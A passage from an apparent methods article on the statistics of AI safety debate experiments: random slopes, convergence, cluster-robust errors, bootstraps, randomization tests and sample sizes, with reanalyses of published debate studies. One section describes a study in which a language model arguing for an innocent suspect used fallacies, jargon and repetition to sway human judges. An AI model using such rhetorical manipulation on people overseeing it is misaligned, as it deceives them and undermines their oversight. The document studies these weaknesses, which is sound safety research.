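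The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they simulated different amounts of variation in the effect, relative to the noise. In the simulations by Barr and colleagues, the effect typically varied between people about as much as single responses varied by chance. Matuschek and colleagues capped the standard deviation of the slopes at 40% of the noise (120 milliseconds against 300). Debate studies are probably closer to the second case. In the worked example with 20 judges and 12 questions, the gap varied by 10 points between judges and 17 between questions, which is 28% and 48% of the noise in a single verdict (about 36 points, or √0.13).

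Leaving out slopes of this size can still produce many more false positives. In the same example, the standard error is 7.2 points with the slopes and about 4.8 without them. If there were no true average gap, a test using 4.8 points would find a significant one about 19% of the time. A selection procedure should in principle keep the slopes when they are needed, but Barr and colleagues object that it discards real variation when the sample is too small to detect it. Twelve questions, or even 20 judges, make a small sample for this purpose.

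Both groups simulated continuous responses such as reaction times. A right-or-wrong verdict carries less information than a reaction time does, and Barr and colleagues concede that using the data to choose random slopes may be easier to justify for such data. Psycholinguists have argued most about which slopes to include, and they still disagree. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* describes maximal and data-driven models as the field's two main approaches to slopes, and notes that including all the random intercepts is not controversial.

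For a debate experiment, a reasonable default is to keep the protocol slopes for judges and questions and to simplify elsewhere first. In simulations, Barr and colleagues found that dropping the correlations between intercepts and slopes did almost no harm, and that even dropping the intercepts was safer than dropping the slope of interest. Researchers can also fix the order of removal in advance. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infant learning across many laboratories, planned to remove slopes for the less central effects first, but to keep all the intercepts until every slope was gone. Barr and colleagues' simulations suggest that the intercepts should instead be removed before the slope of interest.

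### When the model cannot be fitted

Software fits these models by adjusting the coefficients and variances step by step until further steps barely change anything, at which point the model has converged. Models of right-or-wrong data often fail to converge. Eager and Roy simulated 2,500 datasets with 30 to 60 people, about 25 responses each and uneven numbers of responses per condition. The standard program, lme4, failed to converge on 82% of them. In smaller but nearly balanced experiments, with 24 people and up to 24 items, it failed on 7%.

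When a mixed-effects model fails to converge, researchers commonly delete random effects until it does, on the view that the original model was too complicated. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) defend this view in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, arguing that failure usually means the data cannot support the model, whatever the method of estimation. Eager and Roy, however, built datasets in which every true variance in the model was above zero, and conclude that failure to converge is not evidence against a random effect.

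These positions can both be right. A real variance can be too small to estimate from the available data, so the data do not support including the term, but deleting it is still a mistake. Avoiding that mistake matters more in a debate study, because the aim is an accurate standard error for the gap and the variances themselves are of secondary interest.

Perfect scores cause a related problem. In the first code-debate pilot, judges were right in all ten consultancies. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate of the protocol effect, a problem statisticians call quasi-separation. It can also occur within single judges, where it is harder to notice. Collecting more verdicts per judge does not always solve it. Kimball, Shantz and colleagues (2016), in *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data*, reanalysed an experiment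 in which 20 German speakers made 768 decisions each, almost all of them correct. The standard model did not converge even with a single random intercept for participants.

Sometimes the model converges but estimates the variance between judges as exactly zero. *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013) notes that this happens often when there are few groups. Suppose 19 judges give eight verdicts each and the intraclass correlation is 0.05. In about one study in five, the judges' averages would by chance differ no more than if all the verdicts were independent, and a standard estimate of the variance between judges would be zero (calculated for balanced data with a normal approximation). A zero estimate is therefore a poor reason to conclude that judges do not differ. The model would nevertheless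 treat them as identical and could report too small a standard error.

### Tests with few judges, and Bayesian priors

Even a model that fits without trouble can give a misleading p-value. Most software reports a Wald test, which divides β₁ by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. This ignores the uncertainty in the standard error, which depends on variances estimated from a handful of judges. The likelihood-ratio test instead compares how well the model fits with and without the protocol effect. In simulations by Barr and colleagues with 24 people and 12 items, maximal models gave 7.2% false positives with the Wald test and 5.9% with the likelihood-ratio test.

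The likelihood-ratio test is not always safe either. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, warn that both tests can have the wrong rate of false positives in small clustered samples. One correction replaces the normal distribution with a *t* distribution, which requires larger estimates for significance when there are few clusters. Its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the standard error, are difficult to choose. Li and Redden (2015), in *Comparing denominator degrees of freedom approximations for the generalized linear mixed model*, compared five ways of choosing them for yes-or-no outcomes with few clusters of unequal size, as in most debate studies.

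Another correction is the parametric bootstrap, in which researchers simulate many new sets of verdicts from the fitted model, refit the model to each, and see how much the estimate varies. *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects* lists this among its corrections for small samples, which it defines as those with fewer than 50 clusters. Michael and colleagues had 19 judges, and Khan and colleagues had 21.

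Bayesian models solve most of the fitting problems. Before seeing the data, the researcher specifies a prior for each coefficient and variance, which is a distribution describing which values are plausible. The model then combines the priors with the verdicts to give a range of plausible values for each. A weakly informative prior rules out very little, but it keeps estimates from growing without bound. With such priors, Eager and Roy had almost no convergence failures on datasets where lme4 had failed to converge 82% of the time, and Kimball and colleagues could fit all the random effects they wanted to the German data. Chung and colleagues use a simpler form of the same idea, adding a penalty that keeps variances away from zero.

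With few judges, the choice of prior can affect the result. Kimball and colleagues give the standard deviation between participants a prior with a median of 2 on the log-odds scale. If average accuracy were 86%, a standard deviation of 2 would put a judge one standard deviation below average at 45% and one above at 98%, far more variation than debate researchers have reason to expect. Eager and Roy's prior has a median of about 0.67, which would put those judges at a more believable 76% and 92%. The difference between these priors would still matter with 19 judges, though not with thousands, so a debate study should report its result under more than one prior.

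Bates and colleagues maintain that weak priors do not fix a model that is too complex for its data. They are right in the sense that the prior supplies information that the verdicts lack. If the estimated variation between questions just reproduces the prior, the verdicts have added no information about that variation. Even so, the interval for the protocol effect can reflect the uncertainty better than one from a model that sets the variation to zero.

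### The 2023 New York University study

The experiment by Michael and colleagues is a good test of these methods because its main result is close to the threshold for significance. The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the university's debating team, six members of the research team and one master's student. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. A test of proportions, which assumes independent verdicts, gave a p-value of 0.04 for this difference. Another 87 debates and 76 consultancies had GPT-4 as the advocate.

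The article gives percentages, but we can recover the counts. It lists how often each kind of mistake occurred among the wrong verdicts, and those percentages fit 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies. That leaves 130 right out of 154 and 71 right out of 96, a gap of 10.5 points. If the protocols were equally good, the best estimate of accuracy would be 201/250, or 80.4%, and the standard error of the gap would be

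√[0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)] = 0.052, or 5.2 points.

The gap is 2.03 standard errors from zero, giving a p-value of 0.043, which matches the published figure. However, many programs apply a continuity correction by default to account for approximating whole-number counts with a continuous normal distribution. The correction reduces the gap by half of (1/154 + 1/96), or 0.8 points, and the result is no longer significant. Statisticians disagree about whether this correction is too cautious, so neither version is wrong.

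In an appendix, Michael and colleagues check the result with a logistic mixed-effects model of all 413 verdicts. The model has a fixed effect for each of the four protocols, a random intercept for each judge, and a random slope for each judge under each protocol other than human debate. Human consultancy has a coefficient of −0.7 relative to human debate (p = 0.0487). These values imply a standard error of about 0.36 (0.7 divided by 1.97), compared with 0.32 for an ordinary logistic regression on the recovered counts.

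The published p-value of 0.0487 is probably too low if it comes from a Wald test with a normal distribution, as is usual for such models. A rough but common alternative is a *t* distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of judges. The table shows the effect of this and other small changes. All values except the published 0.0487 are calculated from the recovered counts or the published coefficient.

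| Analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| Test of proportions, no continuity correction | 0.043 |
| Same test with continuity correction | 0.063 |
| Same test, no correction, with one more wrong verdict in the debates | 0.059 |
| Published mixed-effects model with judges | 0.0487 |
| Same coefficient, *t* distribution with 18 degrees of freedom | about 0.06 |

These values all represent about the same strength of evidence. The data lean towards debate, but not strongly, and whether the result counts as significant depends on choices that reasonable analysts make differently.

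#### How much the judges differed

Accounting for judges changed little because the model found little variation between them. To convert its judge variance of 0.2 into an intraclass correlation, we compare it with the chance variation in a single verdict, which on the log-odds scale is π²/3, or 3.29:

0.2 / (0.2 + 3.29) = 0.06.

The design effect uses the ρ for verdicts scored 0 or 1, which differs slightly from this value. On that scale, the fitted model implies that judges' true accuracy in human debates has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points and that ρ is only about 0.025. For human consultancy, where the model adds a slope variance of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 13 percentage points and ρ is about 0.09.

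These estimates are imprecise. If the true ρ for human debates were 0.1 and 19 judges each gave eight verdicts, about one study in seven would still produce an estimate of 0.025 or lower (calculated with the same approximation as before). The model's form also affects the comparison between protocols. Because it has no correlation between intercepts and slopes and uses human debate as the reference, the model allows judges to vary more under the other protocols than under human debate, but never less. Barr and colleagues caution that models without this correlation are sensitive to how researchers code the conditions, so a different reference protocol might have given somewhat different results.

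#### What the model leaves out

The model has no terms for the question, the story or the debaters. Michael and colleagues compare variances as evidence that questions and stories matter little. If some questions were much easier than others, verdicts on the same question would tend to agree, and the variance within questions would be clearly lower than the overall variance. For human debates, the variance was 0.15 within questions, 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall.

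This check had too few debates per question to be very informative. The appendix lists 155 human debates, one more than the main text, with an average of 1.45 per question, or about 107 questions. Only questions with at least two debates can contribute, and at most 48 had that many. If each of those had exactly two, the estimate of 0.15 would have a standard error of about 0.03. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2 between verdicts on the same question, the expected estimate would be about 0.11, which is within two standard errors of the result. The check therefore makes a very strong effect of the question unlikely, but a considerable one remains possible.

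Because so few debates share a question, even a correlation of 0.2 within questions would raise the standard error of debate accuracy by only about 6%. Clustering by story matters slightly more, since each story has an average of 2.87 human debates and 1.88 consultancies. A correlation of 0.1 within stories would raise the p-value from 0.043 to about 0.056, assuming equal numbers per story and different stories for the two protocols. If some stories appeared under both protocols, the increase would be smaller, because their effects on accuracy would partly cancel out in the comparison.

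Debaters may matter more, because the same small group argued every case. A fuller model would include random effects for the honest and the dishonest advocate as well as for the judge, question and story. But the human debates and consultancies together contain only 49 wrong verdicts, too few to estimate so many variances without strong priors.

Random effects don't correct for the late start of consultancy in June 2023. Participants' earlier practice may have favored consultancy, but judging a debate is different from questioning a consultant. When regular feedback sessions began, participants were experienced with human debates but still learning how to handle consultancies, which may have put consultancy at a disadvantage. Comparing the consultancies only with debates from June onwards would remove part of the problem but would also shrink the sample.

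#### The two judges who were always right

Two judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. They made up about a tenth of the participants but supplied 23% of the debate verdicts. Without their verdicts, 94 of the remaining 118 are right, and debate accuracy falls from 84% to 80%. The gap to consultancy shrinks from 10.5 points to 5.7, and the p-value of the simple test rises to 0.32. This comparison is uneven because the consultancy figure still includes any verdicts these two judges gave there. The article does not break down consultancy accuracy by judge.

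The lower figure is not a better estimate of how well debate works. Removing the two most accurate judges lowers the average even if all judges are equally able and those two were lucky. If the two are exceptional, they still belong to the population of judges, and people who use debate might well look for judges like them.

The exercise is useful as an influence check, which measures how much a result depends on a few participants. Here, more than 40% of the gap depends on two of the 19 judges. A fairer version would refit the model after leaving out each judge in turn, under every protocol. This would treat good and bad judges alike and show whether the other 17 matter as much.

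## Cluster-robust errors and the bootstrap when clusters are few

A mixed-effects model makes assumptions about how judges and questions vary, such as that skill is normally distributed. Researchers can avoid many of these assumptions by calculating the uncertainty of the accuracy gap directly from how much the results differ between clusters. Economists routinely use such methods, often with dozens or hundreds of clusters. With as few judges and questions as debate studies typically have, the simple versions can be badly wrong, and even the corrected versions cannot make up for having only four stories.

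### Resampling verdicts, judges and questions

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between repeated studies by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For the invented study with 240 verdicts, the ordinary version has four steps:

1. Draw 240 verdicts at random from the data, putting each one back after drawing it. Some verdicts will appear several times and others not at all.
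2. Calculate the accuracy gap in the new sample.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Use the standard deviation of the resulting gaps as the standard error, or the range of the middle 95% as a confidence interval.

The ordinary bootstrap gives a standard error of about 5.2 points, the same as the formula for independent verdicts. It does not keep each judge's verdicts together when resampling, so it also treats them as independent, and more repetitions do not correct this.

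The one-way cluster bootstrap resamples whole judges. Each new sample consists of 20 judges drawn with replacement, each with all of their verdicts. This preserves the correlation within judges, whatever form it takes. But every new sample contains the same questions, so the method doesn't account for the possibility that debate works better on some questions than on others. Resampling questions instead of judges accounts for this but not for the correlation within judges.

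The one-way bootstrap also works poorly with few clusters. With five judges who give equal numbers of verdicts, it underestimates the variance by about a fifth on average. It also cannot produce wrong verdicts that are absent from the data. In the first code-debate pilot, all ten consultancy verdicts were right, so consultancy scores 100% in every new sample. Both wrong verdicts under debate came from one of the four questions, so debate also scores 100% whenever resampling the questions leaves that one out, which happens 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

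If each judge works under only one protocol, a bootstrap sample may contain hardly any judges from one of the two. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, simulated a similar case with six US states, half of which had adopted an imaginary policy. A test using the cluster bootstrap's standard error gave false positives 0.1% of the time instead of 5%. Such a test would also miss most real effects. Drawing the debate judges and the consultancy judges separately ensures that both protocols appear in every bootstrap sample.

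*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) analyses a two-way bootstrap for crossed data. In a debate study, it would draw judges and questions separately, both with replacement, and keep the drawn judges' verdicts on the drawn questions. If a judge is drawn twice and a question three times, that judge's verdict on that question appears six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains a similar example. If the judge never saw the question, the pair contributes nothing.

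Owen compares the methods for a simple average, such as accuracy under one protocol. Let σ²_A be the variance between judges, σ²_B the variance between questions and σ²_E the remaining variance of a single verdict. Let ν_A and ν_B be the average numbers of verdicts per judge and per question, weighted towards the larger clusters. With *N* verdicts, the variance of the average is

(ν_A σ²_A + ν_B σ²_B + σ²_E) / *N*.

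The ordinary bootstrap gives roughly (σ²_A + σ²_B + σ²_E)/*N*. If 20 judges all answer the same 12 questions, it therefore understates the contribution of judges by a factor of about 12 and that of questions by about 20. The two-way version gives roughly

[(ν_A + 2)σ²_A + (ν_B + 2)σ²_B + 3σ²_E] / *N*.

A bootstrap that resamples both judges and questions counts the variance from chance in individual verdicts three times. Chance makes both the judges' averages and the questions' averages differ, so resampling judges includes this variance once and resampling questions includes it again. Combining the two adds it a third time.

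Owen calls the excess mild when clusters are large and σ²_E does not dominate. He had in mind data such as film ratings, with tens of thousands of ratings per film. But in debate studies, clusters are small and luck in single verdicts is usually the largest source of variance. The table shows each method's average result in the earlier worked example, where the gap varied by 10 points between judges and 17 between questions. The values are calculated from that example's variances, assuming a standard deviation of 10 points each for general skill and difficulty.

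| Method | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 5.2 points |
| Resampling judges | 5.2 points |
| Resampling questions | 6.7 points |
| Resampling both | 9.7 points |
| Correct value | 7.2 points |

The two-way bootstrap errs toward overestimating uncertainty, and here it would make a study look as if it had little more than half its actual number of judges, questions and verdicts. This overestimate is smaller in larger studies. With 21 judges, 47 questions and 953 verdicts, as in Khan and colleagues' final test, the same variances would give 2.6 points for the ordinary bootstrap and 5.3 for the two-way bootstrap, compared with a correct value of 4.1.

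Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for crossed data. Owen suggests subtracting twice the ordinary bootstrap's variance from the two-way variance, but warns that the result can be negative. In the worked example, this gives 6.3 points, which is closer but slightly too small. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the two-way bootstrap becomes valid as the numbers of clusters in both directions grow, but that offers little reassurance for a study with 12 questions.

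### Cluster-robust standard errors

Cluster-robust standard errors avoid resampling. We first subtract the average accuracy under the relevant protocol from each verdict, scored 1 or 0, to get a residual. For each judge *j*, we then calculate

*S*ⱼ = (sum of debate residuals)/*n*_D − (sum of consultancy residuals)/*n*_C,

where *n*_D and *n*_C are the total numbers of verdicts under each protocol. The variance of the gap is the sum of the squares of these *S*ⱼ. If a judge's verdicts under a protocol tend to be right or wrong together, the residuals add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. The method does not need an estimate of the intraclass correlation, and the correlation may differ from judge to judge.

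The first code-debate pilot is small enough to calculate the cluster-robust standard error by hand. Debate accuracy was 80%, and each of the five judges gave two debate verdicts. The debate residuals sum to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 for each of the two judges who made an error, and to 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 for each of the other three. The consultancy residuals are all zero. Dividing these sums by the ten debate verdicts gives −0.06 and 0.04, so the variance is 2 × 0.06² + 3 × 0.04² = 0.012 and the standard error is 11.0 points. The gap of −20 points is 1.83 standard errors from zero, and a normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.07.

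This p-value is too low for two reasons. First, the residuals are too small because they measure the distance from the sample's own average, which lies closer to the data than the true accuracy does. Multiplying the variance by *G*/(*G* − 1), where *G* is the number of clusters, corrects for this when clusters are similar. With five judges, the correction raises the standard error to 12.2 points and the p-value to 0.10. Second, the standard error is itself uncertain. Using a *t* distribution with *G* − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom allows for this and raises the p-value to 0.18, which matches the earlier *t*-test on the judges' gaps.

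MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, advise against relying on this correction alone. It is fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favorable cases but can fail even with 200 in unfavorable ones. In simulations they cite, where one cluster held half of all observations, tests at the 5% level had a false positive rate of nearly 50% even with 201 clusters. Debate studies are less lopsided, but workloads can still be quite uneven, as they were in the New York University study.

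Cluster-robust standard errors are also unreliable when only a few clusters receive one of the treatments. If a single judge gave all the consultancy verdicts, the consultancy residuals would sum to zero by construction. The formula would then treat consultancy accuracy as known exactly, although the estimate would depend on one person. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, standard errors in such cases can easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

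They prefer a version that leaves out each cluster in turn, like the influence check described for the New York University data. If gap₍ⱼ₎ is the gap without judge *j*, the variance is

[(*G* − 1)/*G*] × Σ(gap₍ⱼ₎ − gap)².

In the pilot, the gap is −12.5 points when one of the judges who made an error is left out, and −25 when one of the others is. The formula again gives a standard error of 12.2 points, because every judge had the same workload. With uneven workloads the two versions of the standard error differ, and the one based on leaving out one cluster at a time usually gives the more reliable test.

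For crossed data, researchers can calculate the variance once with judges as clusters and once with questions as clusters, add the two, and subtract the variance calculated with each verdict as its own cluster to avoid double counting. This estimate can be negative, and statisticians are still working out when it is valid.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

Cameron and colleagues looked for a method that works with 5 to 30 clusters. The most successful in their simulations was the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every judge and question in place and changes only the residuals. In a debate study, it has these steps:

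1. Assume that the two protocols are equally good and calculate residuals from the overall accuracy. In the invented study this is 79%, so a right verdict has a residual of 0.21 and a wrong one −0.79.
2. Toss a coin for each judge. On heads, keep all of that judge's residuals. On tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
3. Add the residuals back to 0.79 to create artificial data in which the true gap is zero.
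4. Calculate the gap in these data and divide it by its cluster-robust standard error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial ratios at least as far from zero as the real one.

The method compares ratios instead of gaps because the cluster-robust standard error tends to be too small in the artificial data too. This makes the artificial ratios more spread out than a normal distribution, which raises the threshold for significance.

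In simulations by Cameron and colleagues, tests that ignored clustering gave false positives 43% to 50% of the time. Resampling whole clusters and comparing ratios reduced this to about 8%. The wild cluster bootstrap had a rate statistically indistinguishable from 5%, even with five clusters, and also did well in simulations with six US states.

When the method reverses the residual of a wrong verdict, it produces an artificial score of 0.79 + 0.79 = 1.58, which no real verdict could have. This does no harm when the researcher compares average accuracies, but it rules out logistic regression on the artificial data. MacKinnon and colleagues add that little is known about how cluster-robust tests for logistic models behave in small samples. Researchers who use these methods in a debate study should therefore analyse the accuracy gap in percentage points.

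The wild cluster bootstrap can reject the null hypothesis too rarely when very few clusters receive one of the treatments. With one treated cluster, it may almost never reject it. It works better when each judge serves under both protocols.

### Randomization tests and the smallest possible p-value

A randomization test compares the observed gap between protocols with the gaps that other assignments of judges would have produced. Suppose researchers randomly assigned ten of 20 judges to debate and the rest to consultancy. If the protocol makes no difference to any judge, each would have given the same verdicts under the other protocol. The researchers can therefore relabel the judges in all 184,756 possible ways, calculate the gap each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed gap.

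When every judge serves under both protocols, researchers can instead reverse the sign of each judge's gap, which swaps the labels "debate" and "consultancy" for that judge. If workloads are equal, the wild cluster bootstrap does nearly the same thing.

The smallest p-value these tests can produce depends only on the number of clusters. It is one divided by the number of patterns the test compares, or two divided by that number in a two-sided test, because the mirror image of the most extreme pattern also counts.

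| Clusters | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p | Ways to split into equal halves | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.000002 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

A sign-flipping test needs at least six clusters before any result can be significant at the 0.05 level, and a test that compares two equal groups needs eight. The minimum can be higher than the table shows if some clusters have a gap of exactly zero, because a zero has no sign to reverse. In the first code-debate pilot, three of the five judges had a gap of zero. The other two gaps had the same sign, which happens in two of the four possible sign patterns, so the p-value is 0.5.

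MacKinnon and colleagues describe a variant of the wild cluster bootstrap that multiplies each cluster's residuals by one of six values instead of two. Four clusters then give 1,296 possible combinations. The p-value can take more distinct values, but the data still contain only four clusters.

Randomization tests are exact only when the researchers assigned the protocols at random. In the New York University study, consultancy began months after debate, so relabelling sessions would create assignments the researchers could not have made. Without random assignment, sign flipping also requires the gaps to be distributed symmetrically around zero when their average is zero. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) notes that this assumption is often reasonable when each cluster's figure averages many observations. It is less certain with six verdicts per judge under each protocol. For example,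 if debate helped two judges greatly and slightly harmed the other 18, the average gap could be zero even though the gaps were not symmetric.

### Choosing between these methods and a mixed-effects model

Cluster-robust methods are preferable when verdicts cluster along one dimension, the clusters are fairly numerous and similar in size, and the researcher wants only the average gap. Carro and colleagues' deliberation rooms are a good example, since people in a room influence one another in ways that a random intercept describes poorly. MacKinnon and colleagues object to random-effects models mainly because the simplest ones assume that all pairs of observations in a cluster are equally correlated.

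With about six to 20 judges who each serve under both protocols, the wild cluster bootstrap is a good choice for inference about the gap between protocols for judges in general, on the questions used. A randomization test is better still if the researchers assigned protocols at random, and it also works with perfect scores.

A mixed-effects model is usually preferable when a study has few judges and few questions and the conclusion should extend to both. With so few clusters, the two-way bootstrap may overstate the uncertainty considerably, and two-way robust errors are unreliable. The model also estimates how much the gap varies between judges and between questions, which researchers need when they plan the next study. However, these estimates depend partly on the model's assumptions. Checking the result with a second method takes little extra work, and a large disagreement suggests that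 too few clusters are determining the result.

### Rhetorical manipulation in four detective stories

A study of debates about detective stories shows how much the choice of cluster can matter. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks could influence human judges. For each of four stories, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges, who had not read the story, chose between the two suspects based on six turns of debate.

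Each story had one unmanipulated dialogue and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68 dialogues across all stories. In a manipulated dialogue, one side repeatedly returned to its opening account of the facts, argued fallaciously, used jargon or was needlessly wordy. Liu and colleagues made two versions for each combination of technique and side. After exclusions, 369 participants remained, and each judged one dialogue.

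Of these participants, 297 saw a manipulated dialogue. They chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that side was manipulated and 49.7% when the other side was. The reported shift is half of this difference, 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002), which means judges chose the manipulated side about 58.6% of the time instead of 50%. The shifts for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own, with or without correction for multiple tests.

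The p-value comes from a logistic regression with one term for which side was manipulated and none for the story or dialogue. The interval comes from a bootstrap described without any mention of clusters. The appendices contain no clustered analysis of the shift, although they include a comparison of accuracy between stories and a statement that the stories differ in difficulty.

#### Clustering by dialogue

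Verdicts can cluster by dialogue but not by judge, since nobody judged twice. Four or five people read each manipulated transcript (297/64 = 4.6 on average), and an unusually clever or clumsy transcript would affect all their verdicts. The design effect is 1 + 3.6ρ, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same dialogue beyond what the story and the manipulated side explain. General differences between stories matter less, because each story has equal numbers of dialogues with each side manipulated, so a preference for one of its suspects largely cancels out.

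The table divides the published test statistic, a χ² of 9.31, by the design effect and widens the published interval to match.

| ρ within dialogues | Design effect | p-value | 95% interval for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 1 | 0.002 | 2.9 to 14.2 points |
| 0.05 | 1.18 | 0.005 | 2.5 to 14.7 points |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.009 | 2.0 to 15.2 points |
| 0.2 | 1.73 | 0.020 | 1.2 to 16.0 points |
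| 0.3 | 2.09 | 0.035 | 0.4 to 16.8 points |

The result would lose significance only if ρ exceeded about 0.39, which is implausibly high for brief dialogues on which most people disagree. Clustering by dialogue has a limited effect because each dialogue has so few verdicts.

#### Clustering by story

The 17 dialogues about each story are far from independent. They share opening turns, and each manipulated dialogue keeps the other side's turns from the unmanipulated version. A trick may also work well in a story with ambiguous evidence and fail in one with a decisive clue. The four stories are therefore the relevant clusters for conclusions about debates on new stories.

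If we calculate the shift separately for each of the four stories and run a sign-flip test, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/16, or 0.125, even if all four shifts favor the manipulated side. A *t*-test can give a lower p-value because it assumes that the shifts follow a normal distribution. With three degrees of freedom, the average shift must be at least 3.18 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the true shift were the same in every story, the standard error would stay at about 2.9 points and the p-value would typically be about 0.06. If the true shift varied between stories with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error would be about 3.8 points and the p-value about 0.11.

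Four stories provide too little information about how much the shift varies between stories, so these p-values are not evidence that manipulation fails. The sign-flipping test could not have given a significant result even if every judge had followed the manipulated side.

#### A narrower claim

Liu and colleagues could reply that they need not generalize to other stories. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) supports this kind of reply. It argues that the need to adjust depends on how researchers sampled the clusters and assigned the treatments, and that correlation within clusters is not enough by itself to justify adjusting.

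On this view, the published p-value is reasonable for a claim about these 64 manipulated transcripts, because participants received dialogues on a fixed schedule in the order they passed a comprehension check, which is close to random assignment. For a claim about new dialogues produced in the same way from the same four stories, the dialogue-level design effects in the table apply, and the result probably still holds.

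The narrower claim is still useful, because finding some debates in which rhetoric moves judges regardless of the truth is enough to show that debate has a weakness. But we can't treat the 8.6-point figure as an estimate for debates in general. Liu and colleagues also screened their dialogues, rewriting each manipulated one until at least one of six language models changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed away from it. Unscreened manipulation might have less effect.

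### Speaking order in the same study

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (*p* < 0.001). They attribute the difference to speaking order, which they describe as balanced. However, the order was balanced only across stories, not within them. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in *Our Quarterback Is Missing* and *The Diamond Necklace*, and always second in *The Missing Briefcase* and *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy*, so the effect of speaking order can't be separated from differences between the two pairs of stories.

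There are six ways to choose which two of the four stories have the culprit's accuser speak first. Even if the observed choice gives the largest difference, swapping the order in every story gives an equally large one in the opposite direction, so a story-level permutation test cannot produce a two-sided p-value below 2/6, or 1/3. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first two stories and 51% and 29% in the other two. The last two differ by 22 points even though they had the same speaking order, and this gap is as large as the supposed effect of order.

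The narrower claim does not help, because even if we knew the exact accuracy for each of these four stories, we could not tell whether order or some other difference between the stories caused the differences in accuracy.

Judges followed the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This difference reflects only a general preference for the first speaker, who won about 58% of the manipulated debates. Choosing the first speaker means being right in two of the stories and wrong in the other two, so the preference comes from the same comparison between pairs of stories and is not independent confirmation of the related result.

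Other data in the appendices make an order effect somewhat more plausible. If the culprit were easier to identify in the first two stories, other judges should also have done better on them. Readers on the website that published the mysteries did not. Of their guilty votes against the two suspects, 84% and 53% went to the culprit in the first two stories, and 58% and 86% in the other two. The six language models judged the unmanipulated dialogues correctly 5 times out of 12 in the first pair and 8 times out of 12 in the second. However, the website's readers saw the full stories instead of the debates, and language models may find different arguments convincing than people do.

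Reversing the order in half of each story's dialogues would separate the effect of order from the effect of story. This should be fairly easy, because the models wrote their opening accounts and main arguments without responding to each other, and their rebuttals answered a planned claim, not the opponent's actual words. Each story would then give its own estimate of the order effect, and six stories would be enough for a sign-flipping test to reach significance if all six estimates had the same sign.

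## How many judges and questions a plausible accuracy gap requires

When an effect is larger relative to the noise, the estimates from six stories are more likely to agree in sign, and a debate study needs fewer verdicts to detect it.

### The sample-size formula

We start by assuming that each protocol yields *n* independent verdicts. Let *p*_C be the true accuracy under consultancy, *p*_D the true accuracy under debate, *p̄* their average and Δ the gap between them.

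If there were no true gap, the standard error of the estimate would be √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*), and an estimate more than 1.96 times as large would be significant. With a true gap of Δ, estimates scatter around Δ with a standard error of √([*p*_C(1 − *p*_C) + *p*_D(1 − *p*_D)]/*n*). About 80% of them lie above the point 0.842 standard errors below Δ. Power is therefore 80% when this point falls exactly on the significance threshold. Solving for *n* gives

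*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842√(*p*_C(1 − *p*_C) + *p*_D(1 − *p*_D))]² / Δ².

Distinguishing accuracies of 74% and 84% requires (1.129 + 0.481)²/0.1², or 259 verdicts per protocol. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) give the rule of thumb that 80% power requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero.

The table applies the formula to three gaps, with consultancy at 74%, and multiplies the results by two design effects.

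| True gap | Verdicts per protocol, independent | Design effect 1.5 | Design effect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,128 | 1,692 | 2,256 |
| 10 points | 259 | 389 | 518 |
| 15 points | 104 | 156 | 208 |

Halving the gap from 10 points to 5 more than quadruples the number of verdicts needed to detect it. The experiment by Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, which would be about enough for a gap of 15 points.

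The last two columns apply only if the extra verdicts come from extra judges. If each judge works under one protocol and gives 12 verdicts, an intraclass correlation of 0.1 produces a design effect of about 2. Collecting the 1,036 verdicts for a 10-point gap would then take about 86 judges. Twenty judges could not replace them by giving more verdicts each, because ten judges per protocol can provide at most 100 effective verdicts (10/0.1) and each protocol needs 259. At least 26 judges per protocol are necessary, however many verdicts each one gives.

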